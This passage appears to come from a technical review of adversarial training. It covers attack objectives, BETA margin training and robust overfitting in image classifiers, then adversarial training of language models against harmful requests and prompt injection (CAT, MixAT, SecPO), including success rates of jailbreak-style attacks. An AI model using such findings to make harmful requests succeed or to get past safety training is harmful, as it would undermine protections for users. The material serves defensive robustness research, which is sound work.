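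Pushing the attack loss as low as possible is also a poor goal. The most robust networks had an average loss between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images. Some networks classified every training image correctly under PGD, but because of robust overfitting, none of these exceeded 65% accuracy on test images.

The measures predicted robustness much better when two networks differed only in whether training used one attack step or ten. In about 97% of these pairs, the network whose predictions changed less under attack was more robust. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a measure of the search predicts final robustness. But Kim and colleagues used PGD to compute both the measure and the robust accuracy, so a network that had learned to make PGD fail would appear robust by both.

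Kim and colleagues did not include FOSC or the step of first failure among their measures. They released the trained networks, so anybody with enough computing time could add both and replace PGD with AutoAttack. They have already compared the two attacks on 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, measuring the drop in robust accuracy from training to test images with each. The attacks gave nearly the same drop for 28 of the networks. One of the two exceptions was trained with MMA, which, like GAIRAT, treats images differently according to how close they are to the decision boundary.

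## Whether the loss being maximized matches the error that matters

Even if the search always found the maximum and every weight update lowered the robust loss, the classifier could still be easy to fool. The robust loss measures cross-entropy, but an attacker only needs some wrong class to get the highest score.

Cevher illustrates the difference with four classes, the first of which is correct. Suppose one allowed perturbation leads to the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and another to (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25). Under the first perturbation, the network misclassifies the input, and the cross-entropy is 0.71. Under the second, it narrowly classifies the input correctly, but the cross-entropy is 1.35. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy perfectly therefore returns the second, harmless perturbation, and the weight update uses that one. The first perturbation becomes the maximizer only after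 training has pushed the loss at the second below 0.71.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. With $K$ classes, the prediction is right whenever this probability is above $1/2$ and wrong whenever it is below $1/K$. On CIFAR-10, the prediction is therefore right if the loss is below 0.69 and wrong if it is above 2.30, but it could be either if the loss is in between. This ambiguous range disappears with two classes, and its upper limit rises to 4.61 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

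### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robustness researchers usually start from the error rate under the worst attack, then replace the error with cross-entropy because an error count has no useful gradient. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this replacement is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

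Cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the error count, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The defender can therefore limit errors by lowering cross-entropy, but the attacker can raise it without causing an error. Robey and colleagues conclude that attacks on cross-entropy are weak even when they succeed in raising it, and that training on the perturbations they find does not guarantee robustness.

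They work through a classifier with a two-dimensional input and three classes, whose scores are $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$. The first class is correct, and the clean input is $(0,-1)$, where the scores are $(1,0,0)$. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

- The cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are $(0.2,0,0)$ and the loss is 0.970. The answer is still correct.
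- At $(0.57,-0.43)$ the scores are $(0.43,-0.57,0.57)$, so the third class wins, but the loss is only 0.920.

Cross-entropy can increase when the attacker helps both wrong classes a little, but an error requires only one of them to overtake the correct class. In this example, an error exists at every radius between 0.71 and 1, and the exact cross-entropy maximizer misses it. The problem disappears here if the limit applies per coordinate, because both attacks then go to the same corner. But a linear classifier could produce nearly the same two outcomes as Cevher's at opposite ends of one pixel's range, and a cross-entropy attack would then choose the end that causes no error.

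To fix this, Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximize the margin loss instead. For each wrong class $j$, let the margin $m_j(\delta)$ be its score minus the correct class's score at $x+\delta$. Ignoring ties, a perturbation causes an error exactly when some $m_j(\delta)$ is positive. So if any allowed perturbation causes an error, the one that attains the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations does too. This follows almost directly from the definition of an error, but maximizing cross-entropy does not guarantee it with more than two classes.

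The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, now at the perturbation with the largest margin:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^{m},y)\big],\qquad \delta^{m}\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;\max_{j\ne y}\,m_j(\delta).$$

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Here the players have different objectives, so the game is not zero-sum. The training method is called BETA adversarial training, after its "best targeted attack", and each update has four steps:

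1. For every wrong class, choose a starting perturbation.
2. Raise each class's own margin by gradient steps, returning to the perturbation set after each step.
3. Keep the perturbation whose margin ended highest.
4. Take an ordinary weight step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

With ten classes and ten attack steps, this takes 91 backward passes per update, compared with 11 for PGD training. The search is also no easier in principle, because the margin of a deep network has local maxima too. The gradient steps can therefore miss an error, and the guarantee holds only for an exact search.

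The new objective lies between the error and the robust loss. If an error exists, the perturbation $\delta^m$ is one, and its loss is then at least $\ln 2$. Its loss also cannot exceed the maximum, so

$$\ln 2\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{an error exists}]\;\le\;L(\theta,x+\delta^m,y)\;\le\;\phi(\theta).$$

In the four-class example the three quantities are 0.69, 0.71 and 1.35, so the new objective is a much tighter bound on the error.

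The tradeoff is that Danskin's theorem no longer justifies BETA's weight update, because the attack and the update use different losses. If the update changes which perturbation has the largest margin, the cross-entropy at the largest-margin perturbation can rise.

BETA's weight step need not lower BETA's objective, even when the search is perfect and the maximizer is unique. One example has three classes, a single weight $\theta$ and a perturbation $\delta$ in $[-1,1]$, with margins $m_2=1-(\delta-\theta)^2$ and $m_3=2\delta-\theta-2$. Near $\theta=0$, the largest margin is at $\delta=\theta$. With $\delta$ held at 0, raising $\theta$ slightly from 0 lowers the cross-entropy. But raising $\theta$ to 0.1 also moves the attack to $\delta=0.1$, and the loss at the attacked point rises from 1.349 to 1.353.

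### BETA on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and tested two checkpoints from each run, the one that did best on held-out images and the final one. The last column is the final checkpoint's lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks (FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, BETA and APGD). Numbers after the method names are attack steps.

| Training | Clean, best | Clean, last | APGD, best | APGD, last | Lowest of five attacks, last |
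|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% | 83.21% | 44.36% | 42.62% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% | 81.42% | 43.34% | 41.33% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% | 77.20% | 45.00% | 42.90% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 | 87.02% | 86.67% | 41.44% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37% | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11% | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training and PGD training are about equally robust under APGD (44.32% and 44.36%), and BETA's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. Twenty-step BETA needs 181 backward passes per update and beats MART by 0.27 points, about the size of the random variation that Gowal and colleagues found between identical runs.

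BETA has a clear lead only at the last checkpoint. Between the best checkpoint and the last, PGD, TRADES and MART lose about two points under APGD, while ten-step BETA loses 0.2. The APGD column probably understates the difference. The last PGD-trained checkpoint had 42.62% accuracy under APGD but 39.90% under plain ten-step PGD, which is supposed to be the weaker attack. If each method is judged by the lowest of its five results, ten-step BETA leads PGD training by 4.7 points at the last checkpoint.

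The comparison omits the full AutoAttack, so it lacks a gradient-free test that might expose masked gradients. Masking is a concern because Gowal and colleagues, who also used a margin-based attack during training, found signs of it and lower robustness under their strongest test.

On nine of the best networks from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. Targeted APGD, which also uses score differences, did at least as well on all nine with the same number of steps. Margin attacks are therefore good for testing finished networks, but this comparison does not show whether they are better for training.

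There is little later evidence on BETA training. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the comparison and leaves open how fast the method converges and how much data it needs. The usual formulation has changed little. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), which proposes a new training algorithm, still defines the attack as maximizing cross-entropy.

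### Robust overfitting

BETA's main advantage is that it avoids robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed how common this is. The table gives accuracy on test images under PGD, at the best point of training and averaged over the last five epochs. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

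| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10 the decline began soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Smoother schedules did not prevent it, and their best checkpoints were worse. Larger networks overfitted too. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on the weights and several ways of distorting or mixing the training images, and none did better than stopping early. Additional unlabelled images helped at some epochs, but the results varied a lot between epochs.

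Rice and colleagues found that standard PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 56.8% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. That roughly matches the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had looked like a large improvement over standard training. Much of the apparent gain from newer methods came from comparing an early checkpoint of one method with a late checkpoint of another. Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test images, which slightly inflates every "best" figure.

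Even an exact search would leave a gap between training and test images, because the training objective averages only over the images it has.

Robey and colleagues blame the overfitting on the cross-entropy attack and take BETA's flat curves as evidence. The curves could also be flat because BETA's perturbations are less extreme training examples, since their cross-entropy never exceeds that of the exact maximizer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports much milder overfitting at $\varepsilon=2/255$ than at $8/255$, which shows that less extreme attacks can reduce it. Training on only two classes would help separate the explanations. The highest cross-entropy and the largest margin then occur at the same perturbation, so if robust overfitting persisted, the mismatch between them could not be its only cause.

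Researchers have proposed many other mechanisms. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists accounts based on particular subsets of adversarial examples, training stability and how complex a function must be to be robust.

### What a low robust loss guarantees

Cross-entropy training has a good defence against the charge that it offers no guarantee. Robey and colleagues are right that a high robust loss need not mean an error, but a low one does rule errors out, by the same upper bound that justifies the defender's use of cross-entropy:

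$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{robust loss}}{\ln 2}.$$

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) uses this argument for two classes, and it works for any number of classes. A robust loss of 0.07 means that an attacker can fool the network on at most about 10% of inputs. When the robust loss is zero, cross-entropy training and BETA training agree completely.

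In practice the robust loss is rarely that low. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Kim and colleagues trained had an average loss of 0.5 to 1.0 on attacked training images. A robust loss of 0.5 guarantees only that the error is at most 72%, and a loss of 0.693 or more guarantees nothing. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did reach a training loss of 0.0218. If PGD had found the true maxima, at most 3.1% of the training images would have been vulnerable. That bound did not carry over to test images, where the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%.

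When the loss cannot reach zero, the classifier with the lowest robust loss need not have the lowest robust error. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give an extreme example. Two equally common classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any input to any other point in the ball. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. Suppose instead that a classifier's score is $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else, where a positive score means the first class. The attacker can always move an input to a point with the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%. But because the scores are close to zero, the robust loss, $\ln(1+e^{1/n})$, is only 0.744 for $n=10$ and 0.698 for $n=100$, and it approaches the lowest possible value, 0.693, as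 $n$ grows.

The same failure is possible for every convex loss, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss, although these losses lead to the right answer in ordinary classification. But it requires unusual data. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that for two bell-shaped classes of equal width, minimizing a convex robust loss also minimizes the robust error if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between their centres. The same holds for any data whose classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. If $\varepsilon$ is too small to change any image's correct label, the classes must be roughly this far apart, since otherwise some image would be within $\varepsilon$ of both.

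These theorems allow the classifier to be any function, and a restricted model can do worse. In an example from *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), the best linear classifier under a hinge-type loss left 10.4% of inputs vulnerable, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex loss that stops growing for badly misclassified inputs. The paper also claims that no convex loss has the right property for linear models in general, but Robey and colleagues note that later work disputes this.

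### Perturbing embeddings when users send text

Training can also search the wrong set of inputs. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called its embedding. Users can change only the text. Gradient steps do not apply directly to text, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and searching over texts takes a lot of computation. *MixAT* (2025) reports that one method that trains on such searches takes over 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights.

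Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids this search. It runs PGD on the embeddings of a harmful request, within a small distance of their real values, and trains the model to refuse at the perturbed point. The inner maximization is then the same kind as for images.

This set does not contain every text that a user might send, so a low loss over it does not guarantee a low loss on all of them. A reworded request is usually too far from the original to be in the set, and if it has a different number of tokens, no perturbation of the original embeddings can reach it. Most points in the set do not correspond to any text. So even if PGD found the exact maximum and every weight step lowered the robust loss, the model could still comply with a reworded request.

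*MixAT* shows how much this matters by testing Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on harmful requests sent directly and through several kinds of text attack. In the second column of numbers, a request is a failure if any attack succeeded. The last column is the model's score on harmless questions that sound harmful, where a low score means that it refuses too much.

| Training | Harmful direct requests that succeed | Requests that succeed under at least one attack | Score on harmless questions |
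|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Reworded text | 17.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both, as separate examples | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings of reworded text (MixAT) | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

CAT eliminated failures on direct requests, but two thirds of the requests still succeeded under some text attack. On a second model, Llama3-8B, it again eliminated direct failures but lowered the worst-case rate only from 90.0% to 82.5%. MixAT centres the embedding perturbations on reworded requests, which moves the search closer to what users can send, and it cut the failures to 15%. The rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 requests, so the difference between 15.0% and 22.5% is probably only three requests.

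Training on the wrong set can still help, as CAT's drop from 100% to 67.5% shows. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a linear transformer, a simplified model that learns from examples in its prompt. It proves an upper limit on the model's error under attacks on the prompt, and the limit falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations grows. Real language models are not linear, so the result explains how protection could carry over but does not predict how much of it will.

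*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on adversarial text of one length can also defend against adversarial text that is quadratically longer.

Embedding perturbations did not help in *SecPO* (2026), which studied a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model is processing. The baseline trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a fixed set of text attacks, and 1.8% of injections then succeeded on a standard test. The researchers replaced the text attacks with ten embeddings optimized during training and tried six configurations, varying where the embeddings went and how long the search ran. Between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections succeeded. One model and six configurations cannot rule out a better version, but the researchers used text attacks for the rest of their experiments.
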